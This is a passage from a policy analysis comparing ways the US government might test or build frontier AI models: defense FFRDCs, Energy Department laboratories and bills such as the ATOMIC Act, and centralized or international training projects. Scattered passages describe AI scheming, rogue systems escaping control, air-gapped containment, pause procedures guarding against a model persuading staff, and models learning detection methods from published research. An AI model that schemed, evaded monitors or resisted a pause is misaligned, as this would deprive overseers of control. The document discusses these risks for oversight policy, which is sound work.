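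Liu would keep the order's goals and have FFRDCs do the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), a page that includes the whole proposal, lists five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order develop the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department assigns the work to a suitable FFRDC, and the developer gives that center access directly.
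3. The center tests the model in an isolated, secure computing environment and keeps full records. It might check whether the model can find and exploit security weaknesses and whether its safeguards withstand repeated jailbreak attempts.
4. The center sends the department a classified report. For each standard, it states that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it or remains undetermined, and it explains the methods and their limits.
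5. The NSA director considers the report and makes the final decision.

Liu's plan borrows from FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. In FedRAMP, independent assessors test a service and write a report, and an agency official decides whether to accept the risk. But an AI developer would still face a secret test, whereas FedRAMP's security requirements are public, so a cloud company can prepare for the assessment and dispute a finding.

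The plan answers only some of the order's critics. An FFRDC could find errors in the NSA's judgment, but its classified reports would not tell the public how the government decides. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that developers cannot see or contest the benchmark and cannot decline the label (Breaking Defense, 2026). Tech Policy Press called for an unclassified account of the abilities that lead to designation, the standard of evidence and the director's procedure. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in Fortune (2026) that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it.

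Liu proposes that NIST invite public comment and then publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. An applicant might have to show a specific need related to critical infrastructure, good security and a willingness to record how it uses the model. The criteria would also weigh the public benefit against the commercial advantage of early access. Liu warns that without published rules, well-connected companies could get powerful models first.

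The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) disputes that the program is voluntary. It points out that Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on June 12, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If developers feel they have to take part, Liu's concern about low participation matters less, and accurate testing becomes more important because a company could not easily avoid the consequences of a mistake.

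### Speed and cost against mission

Using existing centers would save time at the start because the agreements, buildings and staff are already in place. The Defense Department could also skip the ten conditions if the tests fit the centers' current missions.

Liu suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, or a smaller one-year pilot if money is short. These figures are rough, and Liu calls for a formal estimate from the department and the centers. The money would pay for 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. At that volume, the later annual budget works out to about $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation.

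The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years annually, including 20 to 30 for the evaluations. That is less than 1 percent of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress lets the Defense Department assign to its FFRDCs. The limit would still be a constraint, because the department would have to use spare capacity, take people from other projects or ask Congress to raise it.

Testing each model could take longer with an outside assessor, as Liu acknowledges. At roughly one staff-year per evaluation, a center would need about a dozen people to finish in 30 days. Two or three developers submitting models at the same time could occupy the whole team. Liu treats the 30 days as the time available for the assessment, but the order applies that limit to government access to models already covered. The order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, so a slow assessor could delay a release before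 the 30 days began.

The centers' missions are a smaller problem for Liu's plan than for ALRT. The classified work on software vulnerabilities in Liu's plan is close to what the four centers already do, while ALRT's work on financial stability, training for civilian agencies and commercial standards is much further from defense research. According to the Congressional Research Service, the presumed benefits of an FFRDC include detailed knowledge of its sponsor's needs and the ability to respond to them quickly. The sponsor of these centers is the Defense Department.

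Liu cites earlier work by a defense center, the Software Engineering Institute. It helped the department create the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a system for checking military contractors' security, and helped train the workforce for it. This shows that an FFRDC can help write a standard and teach people to use it, but not that one can apply a secret standard to a new AI model within weeks.

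The centers would also be more independent of AI developers than of the NSA. Liu argues that the centers have no stake in the result because their agreements restrict outside work and developers do not control their funding. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which funds the centers. The NSA also sponsors one of the four, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Using that center would do little to separate the assessor from the agency that helps set the standard.

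Anthropic might have particular reason to distrust a defense center. As of August, it was in a legal dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax limits on military uses of its models. Liu concedes that FFRDCs are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on the current process. That seems right if the center keeps its own records and can report results the NSA dislikes.

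Government auditors have criticized FFRDCs for weak oversight, noncompetitive contracts and work outside their missions. Liu replies that these are problems of governance and cost that do little to reduce the centers' technical ability. This is only a partial answer, because the plan mainly aims to make the government's decisions more credible, and poor oversight could undermine that even if the tests were technically sound.

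CAISI is the obvious alternative because it already has testing agreements with developers. Liu argues that CAISI's budget is too small for it to produce enough evaluations in 30 days, and that the security agencies are unlikely to give classified responsibilities to an office that works with the public. Congress could address the budget problem by giving CAISI more money. The argument about classified work is weaker because CAISI already leads a task force that includes the NSA.

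No agency appears to have publicly answered Liu's proposal by early December 2026. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA already uses FFRDC staff for some of its testing.

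## The case for the Energy Department's national laboratories

Like the Defense Department, the Energy Department already has research centers that could test AI models. It has 17 national laboratories, all but one of them FFRDCs. Since 2023, members of Congress have introduced four main bills that would give the department a role in AI testing. All four are substitutes for a new national laboratory such as NAIL, because they would instead add programs or research centers to a department that already has buildings and staff.

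| Bill | Introduced | What it would create | Must companies take part? | Money it would authorize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy AI Act | July 2024 | An AI program, at least eight research centers and a risk evaluation program | No | $2.4 billion a year for five years, later removed |
| TEST AI Act of 2025 (first version 2023) | May 2025 | Testbeds shared by NIST and the Energy Department | No | None |
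| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | A testing program for the most powerful models | Yes | None |
| ATOMIC Act | July 2026 | A testing program for nuclear risks | Yes, the largest developers | None mentioned by its sponsors |

### What the laboratories already have

Senator Joe Manchin, who chaired the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, made his main argument at a September 2024 hearing. He said the government did not "need to start from scratch" and should build on what the department already had. The committee published the hearing as *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025).

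The laboratories' knowledge of nuclear weapons would be their hardest asset to replace. If a chatbot gives a confident answer to a tester's request for help with a weapon design, only someone who knows how real weapons work can tell whether the answer is dangerous or nonsense. Much of that knowledge is secret, and a company's safety staff or a private auditor would normally have no right to see it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous Energy Department agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile, oversees laboratories whose staff work with this knowledge every day.

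The department also runs some of the world's fastest computers. By the time of the hearing, Oak Ridge and Argonne had exascale machines, which can perform at least a billion billion calculations a second, and Lawrence Livermore was about to get one. Testing a finished model takes far less computing than training it, but testers would need large machines if they wanted to run thousands of copies of a model as agents or repeat an attack many times to find a rare failure. Some of the department's computing is classified, so staff could test a model on secret material without sending the material to a company.

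The security of the sites is less clear. Senator John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, told the hearing that the department and its laboratories had failed to take Chinese espionage seriously. He also complained that the department had commissioned a study of the problem from MITRE and then classified it. The committee counted about 40,000 foreign citizens with access to the laboratories' premises, information or technology in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. The count does not separate open science from sensitive work. Still, a laboratory that held the weights of an unreleased model (the numbers needed to copy it) would have to keep them away from most of these people.

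The laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the text of Manchin's bill in AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). The bill includes no estimate of how many of them could evaluate a frontier model. It would have required the department to hire and train at least 500 new researchers, which suggests that its sponsors did not think the existing staff were enough.

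### Bills that would leave testing voluntary

Senator Ben Ray Luján and five colleagues introduced the first TEST AI Act in October 2023 as *S. 3162* (2023). The Senate Commerce Committee sent it to the full Senate on December 17, 2024, according to The Lobby News' *TEST AI Act of 2024*, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

Luján tried again with the *TEST AI Act of 2025*. Under this version, NIST would work with the Energy Department on a pilot program of testbeds, or facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests, to find out whether they can help produce standard ways of measuring AI systems. The Commerce and Energy Departments would have 180 days to sign an agreement giving NIST access to Energy's staff and facilities. A working group of up to ten people from government, business and universities would then write a strategy for measuring properties such as reliability,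 privacy, bias and a system's tendency to leak data.

NIST would have to build the testbeds within two years of the bill becoming law. If the earlier steps took all the time allowed, NIST would have about three months left to build them. The Energy Secretary would also decide how much access NIST needed, so the laboratories' own work could take priority over NIST's tests.

The bill covers only AI systems that federal agencies use. NIST could test a commercial model that an agency had adopted but could not demand one from a developer before release. The bill authorizes no money, although NIST would later report to Congress on what the program needed. As of April 2026, AIP's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST) AI Act* listed no action after the bill's introduction.

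In July 2024, Manchin and Senator Lisa Murkowski introduced a much larger proposal, the Department of Energy AI Act. It would have authorized $12 billion over five years for an initiative called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Six days after the bill's introduction, the Energy Department announced the details of FASST. The department promised to "build the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" but needed Congress to pay for them, as Dabbs (2024) reported in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*.

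FASST had four parts: the department would prepare scientific data for training AI, build new computing systems, develop safe and trustworthy models, and adapt those models to problems in science, energy and national security. Helena Fu, who directed the department's office for emerging technologies, told the Senate hearing that the department needed models that "deeply understand science, math, physics, and chemistry." FASST was mostly a plan for using AI, with safety research included in the third part alongside an instruction to develop the department's own "best-in-class" models.

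The bill's research centers would also have applied AI to the department's missions, and the bill did not direct them to test companies' models. The department would have chosen laboratories by competition to host at least eight centers, each with $30 million or more a year for five to seven years. Eight centers at the minimum funding would have cost $240 million a year, a tenth of the total.

The bill placed testing in a separate AI risk evaluation and mitigation program. The department would have consulted the defense, intelligence, homeland security and commerce agencies and drawn up a list of risks. The bill specified several of these, including models that could produce classified information, help someone make a nuclear or biological weapon, or write dangerous malware, and models that deceive their operators or act on their own against human intentions. It separately called for research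 on alignment, which it defined as making AI systems behave as people intend.

The bill would not have required companies to submit their models. The department would have sought partnerships with companies and protected any information they shared. AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron signed a letter supporting the bill. They make chips and computers, so they stood to gain from a program that would buy a lot of both.

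In November 2024, the committee approved a new version of the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) that kept the centers, the 500 researchers and the risk program but removed the $2.4 billion a year and the minimum for each center. The House Science Committee had approved a House counterpart on September 25, a week after its introduction, according to AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act of 2024*. Neither bill became law.

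### Bills that would make testing compulsory

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program of classified tests for any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but the change would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution.

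Developers of these systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data, weights and details of how they built the model. A developer that refused could not release the system, even as open source, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Neither an FFRDC nor CAISI has this power over companies.

The bill would let a developer release a model that did badly on the tests, as long as the developer had taken part and supplied what the department asked for. The bill sets no deadline for the department to finish testing, and it is unclear whether a developer could release a model while waiting for the results.

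The department would look for signs of "adverse AI incidents." These include attacks on critical infrastructure, an adversary's use of AI as a weapon, and scheming, which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system. They also include serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets, subjects on which the Energy Department has no obvious expertise. The definition of losing control of an AI is broad enough to cover any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which might include a chatbot that ignores a request for a short answer.

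The bill does not mention the national laboratories, although supporters of an Energy Department role usually point to them. The Secretary could assign the work to the laboratories or to headquarters staff, and could give part of it to outside assessors, whom the bill encourages the department to use. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. The program would develop options, including "potential nationalization," for dealing with artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

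Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objected that the bill would create a "de facto regulatory scheme" and would certainly lead to active regulation. The first claim seems right, since a company that wanted to sell a large model would have to take part. The review also noted that the bill provides no new money. Without it, the department would have to take staff and computers from its other work to test every leading model.

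The proposal also conflicted with the administration's policy. FedScoop reported that it came as President Trump was moving away from the previous administration's emphasis on safety. As of June 2026, LegisLetter listed no action on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

The next compulsory plan, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act*, or ATOMIC Act, was much narrower. Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced it on July 27, 2026. The NNSA would run the program, and the national laboratories would test models for nuclear risks and help develop ways to contain them.

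According to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), the bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" as any of the following:

- an AI system generating information or help that is likely to let someone unlawfully develop, acquire or use a nuclear weapon or nuclear material
- an AI system generating restricted data, the legal category for secret information about nuclear weapons and materials
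- loss of control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities
- a foreign adversary or terrorist organization gaining unauthorized access to such a system, manipulating it or interfering with it
- scheming related to nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles.

The item on restricted data shows why the sponsors chose the laboratories. A model might work out a secret fact from public physics alone, and only someone with the right clearance could recognize that it had done so.

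KSL reported that the bill would cover any developer that had invested $2 billion in AI over the previous five years or had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. (KSL gives the 10^26 figure as operations "per second," but it is almost certainly a total, since no computer comes close to that speed.) The sponsors' announcement, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), mentions only the $2 billion threshold. The difference may not matter much for now, because the companies KSL lists as probably having used enough computing are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

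A cheaper model could fall below both thresholds. When the reporter asked about smaller companies, Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio described how the Chinese company DeepSeek had put millions of questions to American chatbots and recorded the answers. A model trained on such answers might pick up some dangerous knowledge at a fraction of what the original cost. Testing the original American model would help, because the copier could learn only from the answers it got, but a laboratory might never test the copy.

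The bill would require covered developers to provide secure access and technical information, and would protect their trade secrets. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor KSL's report mentions a fine or a ban on releasing a model that performs badly. Jacobs called the measures "common-sense guardrails," while Caprio said the program was "not putting guardrails on" AI and that any such rules would come later. The department would report to Congress within a year, then annually until the program ended after seven years. When ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) appeared on July 29, the bill was before the House Science Committee and the House was about to begin its August recess.

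The ATOMIC Act's narrow subject also fits a restriction that Congress had already placed on the NNSA. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117* limits the agency's AI spending to its nuclear security missions, which would allow tests for nuclear risks but not for damage to labor markets. The law lets the NNSA's laboratories support other departments' national security AI programs if the customer pays the full cost and the nuclear work does not suffer. CAISI could therefore hire Los Alamos for such a program, but Commerce would have to pay. The law also allows a national security AI program elsewhere in the Energy Department, for instance at Oak Ridge or Argonne, which are not NNSA laboratories.

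### The Genesis Mission

While Congress considered these bills, the White House gave the laboratories a different job. President Trump's executive order of November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, directs the Energy Secretary to set up and run the American Science and Security Platform, the mission's shared infrastructure. The Secretary must combine the department's resources in one secure system, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Launching the Genesis Mission*. The president's science adviser leads the mission overall and coordinates the other agencies.

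The platform is supposed to run robotic laboratories and produce scientific foundation models, which are large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) lists priority areas including biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, space exploration, quantum science and semiconductors. The Department of Energy announced that the mission would use all its laboratories' computers and data to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

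These are all uses of AI for science. Someone who trains a model to predict how a new alloy will behave wants accurate predictions about alloys, while someone who evaluates a commercial chatbot wants to know what it will do when a user lies to it or when it has a chance to evade its instructions. Both kinds of work could use the same computers and some of the same people, but a laboratory could meet every goal of the Genesis Mission without testing a company's model for safety.

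The Genesis Mission resembles FASST in its emphasis on data, computing and scientific models. FASST depended on Congress for new money, whereas the mission began without a defined budget. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies for research awards, datasets and facilities, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). ExchangeMonitor reported that the Energy Department had selected 278 projects involving 342 institutions.

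This growth could help a future testing program, because the laboratories would gain equipment, as well as staff who understand large models. It could also make such a program harder to start, because a laboratory director with Genesis projects to deliver might be reluctant to lend the best AI researchers to one that has no budget.

### What Los Alamos asked for

Los Alamos called for sustained investment in its computers, data and staff in a short brief, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*. The laboratory would use its experimental data, including unique data from weapons tests, to build "frontier-class" models for defense and research. This plan overlaps with proposals for a government site to train frontier models. The laboratory would also speed up the design and production of nuclear weapons and improve the detection of nuclear, biological and cyber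 threats.

The brief lists evaluating the "reliability, safety, and security" of AI as one of seven aims, but it does not explain how Los Alamos would do the evaluations or what they would cost. It is better evidence that the laboratory wants a large AI program than that it wants to become the country's main tester of commercial models.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet make a fuller argument for testing. Generous and Cook work at Los Alamos, and Pruet is a guest scientist there who previously directed its National Security AI Office. The United States plans its defenses decades ahead, but they argue that AI could let an adversary find a new weapon, or a weakness in an old one, much faster than those plans assume. They add that no theory predicts what a very large number of AI agents might discover, so the government has to run the search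 itself.

They illustrate this with cryptography. Six human experts might cost about a million dollars to produce one promising but unlikely idea for breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Even if each idea had a tiny chance of success, a country with enough computing power could keep trying.

Generous and colleagues therefore proposed an "AI Factory for Defense Science," with enough computing to run agents at this scale. It would develop new defenses and run national security evaluations to warn officials what a powerful model could do before many others had one. The factory would test what a hostile government could achieve with thousands of copies of a model working together, whereas most chatbot tests check how a model responds to one user at a time. A small civilian office would find the factory's tests hard to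 reproduce.

They also recommended studying rogue AI, meaning a system that has escaped human control, on a machine disconnected from outside networks. They thought such a system might be unlikely in the near term but wanted the government to prepare teams and resources. They worried that AI models learn about methods for catching bad behavior from published research. This is a good reason to keep some tests secret, although secrecy would also stop outside researchers from finding mistakes in them.

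### Whether the laboratories understand commercial models

One objection is that these laboratories have more expertise in weapons and supercomputers than in the behavior of models built by companies. Some of the best evidence comes from Los Alamos itself. In March 2025, Jason Pruet, then director of the laboratory's AI office, said that companies were "so far ahead" that working with them was "the only possible path" (Dickman, *Q&A with Jason Pruet*, 2025). He also said that recent advances in AI reasoning made it feel "like we're behind."

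Computing is part of the problem. Pruet said that Venado, the laboratory's AI supercomputer, had 2,500 graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models, while a typical university might have 50 or 100. But Generous and colleagues wrote that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a $100 billion computer. They added that the defense establishment had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important needs, mostly because it lacked suitable computing infrastructure and bought technology too slowly.

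People who know Los Alamos well also blamed the laboratories' own structure and culture, and proposed a dedicated organization inside the laboratories that could work outside the usual procedures. This weakens the argument that the Energy Department could start quickly because everything is already in place. Los Alamos has buildings and cleared staff, but they thought it would need a new organization to work with frontier AI.

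Supporters can reply that a tester does not have to match the AI expertise of the company that built the model. An OpenAI employee may know far more about how a model was trained and still be unable to tell whether its answer about a warhead is correct. The company can supply the model and explain its safeguards, and the laboratory can supply the nuclear knowledge. Maloy told the Deseret News that people in different parts of the government were already evaluating the risks AI poses to highly classified information. The department's experts also take part in CAISI's task force on national security risks.

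Some evidence suggests that the laboratories can also work on large models. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge told the Senate hearing that the laboratory had worked with AMD and Microsoft on software that could train a model with a trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on its Frontier supercomputer. This shows that Oak Ridge's engineers can handle models of that size, but not that they can tell when a model is deceiving its users, which is a different skill.

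Gleason's other, more relevant example is that Oak Ridge, Los Alamos, Pacific Northwest and Lawrence Livermore had each set up a group to defend AI systems against attack. These groups study how an adversary could manipulate a system into making bad decisions, for instance by planting false information on websites that developers use for training. This work resembles some of CAISI's security testing. Gleason did not say how large the groups were or whether they had tested a frontier model.

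The reply is therefore convincing for nuclear risks and reasonable for some kinds of security testing, where the laboratories would bring knowledge that companies lack. It is much less convincing for general deception, everyday reliability or effects on the economy. The ATOMIC Act would keep the laboratories close to what they know best. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make the Energy Department responsible for all of these questions, and the department would have to hire or borrow much of the expertise to answer them.

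## The case for a government facility that trains and studies frontier models

Most of the Energy Department bills would have government staff test models that companies had already built. Samuel Hammond wanted the government to host the training of the most dangerous models, pay for some of them and study them from the inside. He proposed this in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, a May 2023 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The project would be a new institution under the Energy Department or another civilian agency such as NIST. Hammond did not say whether it would be an FFRDC.

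### Hammond's five functions

The project would first coordinate the leading companies, which Hammond named as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols, and he hoped they would also slow their race. Hammond wanted the government to compel the companies to join this public-private venture and federal officials to supervise it.

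The venture would first sort AI research into three tiers, much as biology laboratories have safety levels:

- **Green:** work that uses or extends existing large models, which in 2023 meant nearly all commercial products. Companies would carry on as before.
- **Orange:** models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Companies would disclose their plans, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the weights private.
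- **Red:** the riskiest research, including training runs so large that companies could conduct them only in secure government data centers.

Disclosure rules for the riskier work would cover every AI company under US jurisdiction. Hammond suggested setting the thresholds between tiers by computing power and adjusting them if someone found a more efficient way to train. The thresholds would have needed to change quickly, because by 2026 a fixed one just above GPT-4 would have put much of the industry in the orange tier, including developers of models that anyone can download.

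For the second function, the government would build air-gapped data centers, which have no connection to outside networks, so that a powerful model could not escape onto the internet. The third function would take place largely in these data centers. The government would compel the companies to work together on safety research and to train and test risky models there. Staff would push the models to their limits to see whether they became deceptive or sought power.

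The fourth function would give academics and other outside scientists a place to study the inner workings of large models. That access is hard to reconcile with the secrecy of the red tier, so Hammond would make only some of the data centers top secret and use the others mainly for interpretability research. Finally, a government cloud service would let agencies train models on sensitive data without giving the data to a company. Hammond also saw the service as a hedge against "runaway corporate power."

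### Research that companies underfund

Hammond's economic argument is that the market funds too little research into what powerful models can do and how they work, which he calls a market failure. Specifically, it is a public-goods problem. Everyone benefits from knowing how to make AI safe, including people who paid nothing for the research, so a company that funds it captures only part of the value.

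Hammond's clearest example is interpretability. The research takes a lot of labor, few researchers have unrestricted access to a large model, and fewer still can afford to run extensive experiments on one. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons (small computing units) in the much older GPT-2. Only about 1,000 neurons had explanations that accounted for at least 80 percent of their behavior, partly because efficient models pack several features into the same neuron. A developer could train a less efficient model that was easier to understand, but Hammond saw no company eager to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one.

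Hammond made a similar argument about models too large to sell. A company has little reason to train a model that would cost more to train than customers would pay, so nobody learns what it can do until computing becomes cheaper. The government could train it years earlier and find out. It could also train models to behave badly on purpose to see how AI systems might fail, which Hammond thought was too risky for a private company to do.

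Companies pay for some of this research, and Anthropic has a team that looks for ways its safety methods could fail. Glenn Lockwood, who has worked on supercomputing for both government and industry, adds that worried employees have founded safety-minded AI companies with private money. Hammond could reply that companies still do too little. But a market failure justifies public spending; it doesn't determine what the government should buy. Grants, computing time and access to existing models would relieve much of the shortage of interpretability research. The government would need to train frontier models itself only if it wanted to study models that no company would build.

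Training frontier models is the most dangerous part of the plan. Hammond conceded that the project might leap straight to a superintelligence, but he preferred to find out under controlled conditions. He reasoned that if such a system was nearly impossible to control, either disaster would come anyway or the project would produce solid evidence for stopping. He gave little weight to the possibility that the project itself would cause a disaster that companies, moving more slowly, would have had time to prevent.

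### A "CERN for AI"

Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, sketched an international version. CERN is the European physics laboratory where many countries jointly pay for and manage expensive instruments. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, would have a growing group of companies and countries do the same for civilian AI, in four steps:

1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centers.
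2. Speed up safety research and agree on a plan for building more capable models.
3. Pool computing power and talent to develop AI well beyond human intelligence.
4. Share the benefits around the world, often through weaker versions of the models.

Security comes first because anyone who built the most capable model before securing it would probably have it stolen. In the second step, rival companies would attack one another's models to find flaws, and outside scientists would study them on site or through special software. The public would also help decide how much risk to accept. Brundage gives the example of accepting a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in exchange for the next level of capability.

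Brundage admits that the idea has a low "policy readiness level" and considers the lack of a detailed plan the biggest obstacle to support. He leaves open how companies would sell the project's inventions, what to do about military AI, and whether the project would be a government agency, a nonprofit or an international organization.

William MacAskill later filled in many of these details in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at least as capable as people at essentially every mental task. MacAskill based the project on Intelsat, which countries founded to run communications satellites. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two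 thirds of the founding members. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the models, and members would ban frontier training elsewhere. MacAskill also drafted a treaty, but he expected many of the specifics to be wrong and did not plan to continue the work.

Other plans use the same comparison for non-American projects. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes a European institution, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership to make its members less dependent on the United States and China.

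### Safety rules for a centralized project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, took no position on whether the US government should centralize AI development. She interviewed experts about how to reduce the danger if it did, and proposed seven features:

- rules for reporting dangerous capabilities, with protection for whistleblowers
- procedures for pausing work
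- a board that can block risky decisions
- internal auditors and a separate team that estimates risk
- a division that follows foreign AI projects and prepares for diplomatic crises
- a project, probably at an Energy Department laboratory, to develop ways of checking whether countries obey AI agreements
- limits on the use of AI to speed up AI research.

Under the pause procedures, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, as a Toyota factory worker can stop the production line. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The person who carried out the request would stay away from the model, so the model could not persuade them not to pause. This addresses a weakness of Hammond's air gap, which would keep a model off the internet but would not stop it from influencing the staff.

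Civilian technical experts would sit on the board. Congress would give it authority, whereas the Manhattan Project's scientific panel could only advise. Staff would have to present evidence that the next step was safe before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model internally and before giving it new access. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to make a complete safety case for very advanced models before they can be trained, so she expects the project would have to pause.

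### The US-China commission's race to AGI

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* also calls for a program like the Manhattan Project, but one "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund the program, and the executive branch would get authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which means orders for them would be filled first. The recommendation does not call for a laboratory or for safety research.

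Commissioner Michael Kuiken confirmed to Axios (2025) that the work would be done through contracts with companies. Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, he acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government.

| Proposal | Main aim | Who would train the models | New laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond | Understand dangerous models early | Companies and the government, at government sites | Yes |
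| Brundage | Develop advanced AI safely for the world | Companies and countries together | Yes, international |
| MacAskill | Develop AGI without giving one country full control | Companies under contract to the project | Yes, international |
| US-China commission | Reach AGI first | Companies under contract to the government | No |

The difference in aims would not necessarily make Hammond's project slower. He wanted the government to build models far more powerful than companies could afford, and a rival government might not care whether the United States meant to study or use them.

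### What it would cost, and who could build it

Rising costs have weakened Hammond's plan. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and thought several billion dollars would let the government go far beyond it. The original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, enough for at least 120 GPT-4 runs. But MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he wants his project to train on a scale perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. A single trillion-dollar run would equal five years of federal research spending, which Schneier and Sanders (2026) put at about $200 billion a year in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*.

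A government facility would need a very large computer just to match the leading companies. The Centre for Future Generations estimated that a European public project would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with them by 2026. By comparison, Los Alamos' AI supercomputer has 2,500 graphics processors.

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood doubted that the government could train and study frontier models alone. He was responding to a 2024 proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator for publicly owned AI, from chips to applications. He wrote that training separate frontier models so that the government could inspect them was "not tractable, full stop." He pointed out that the Energy Department's supercomputers already depend on private partners. The contractor UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and companies such as IBM and HPE build the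 machines.

Lockwood said he would love to see a leading government supercomputer finish training a trillion-parameter model, rather than run the training for a few steps and publish a paper. His remark is a reason to read Oak Ridge's testimony to the Senate with caution. He also worried that an expensive data center could sit idle whenever Congress failed to pass a budget.

Hammond's plan can accommodate much of this criticism, because companies would do their own red-tier training at the government's sites. Brundage suggests that companies could share government-provided power and physical security but keep separate chips. The government would then pay mainly for the site. That arrangement would not help with models too large to sell, since no company would pay to train them.

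Security is the best reason for the government to host training. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign government from stealing a model's weights. But Lockwood thinks leading companies protect their facilities at least as well as the government protects classified data centers.

### Concentration of power

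A single project would put the most capable models under one authority. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that government ownership or central control would replace competition with political decisions and threaten free speech. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. MacAskill also considers the concentration and abuse of power a major drawback of centralizing AI development. Hastings-Woodhouse excluded the problem from her study.

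Supporters can reply that power is already concentrated. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of AI companies with the president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because a few executives decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. But those executives compete with one another and answer to the government. A government project would have no such checks unless its founders created them.

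Brundage would therefore keep the models in one place but spread out the decisions, for instance by letting randomly chosen members of the public make some of them. MacAskill would add physical checks. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. Hammond's plan, which involves only the United States, has no comparable safeguard.

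In the 2026 debate about public ownership, Schneier and Sanders proposed turning OpenAI and Anthropic into something like national laboratories under democratic control, but only if the companies failed financially. Neither had failed by early December 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had privately suggested that the government take an ownership stake. A stake could give the public a share of the profits, but it would not by itself give scientists a laboratory or a model to study.

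### Whether it would speed up a race

A national project could alarm other countries and push them to speed up their own AI development, even if its managers cared mainly about safety. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises this objection but also replies that, with a national project, a government that wanted to slow or stop AI development at home would have fewer developers to deal with. The project could also switch to building the technology needed to enforce a halt.

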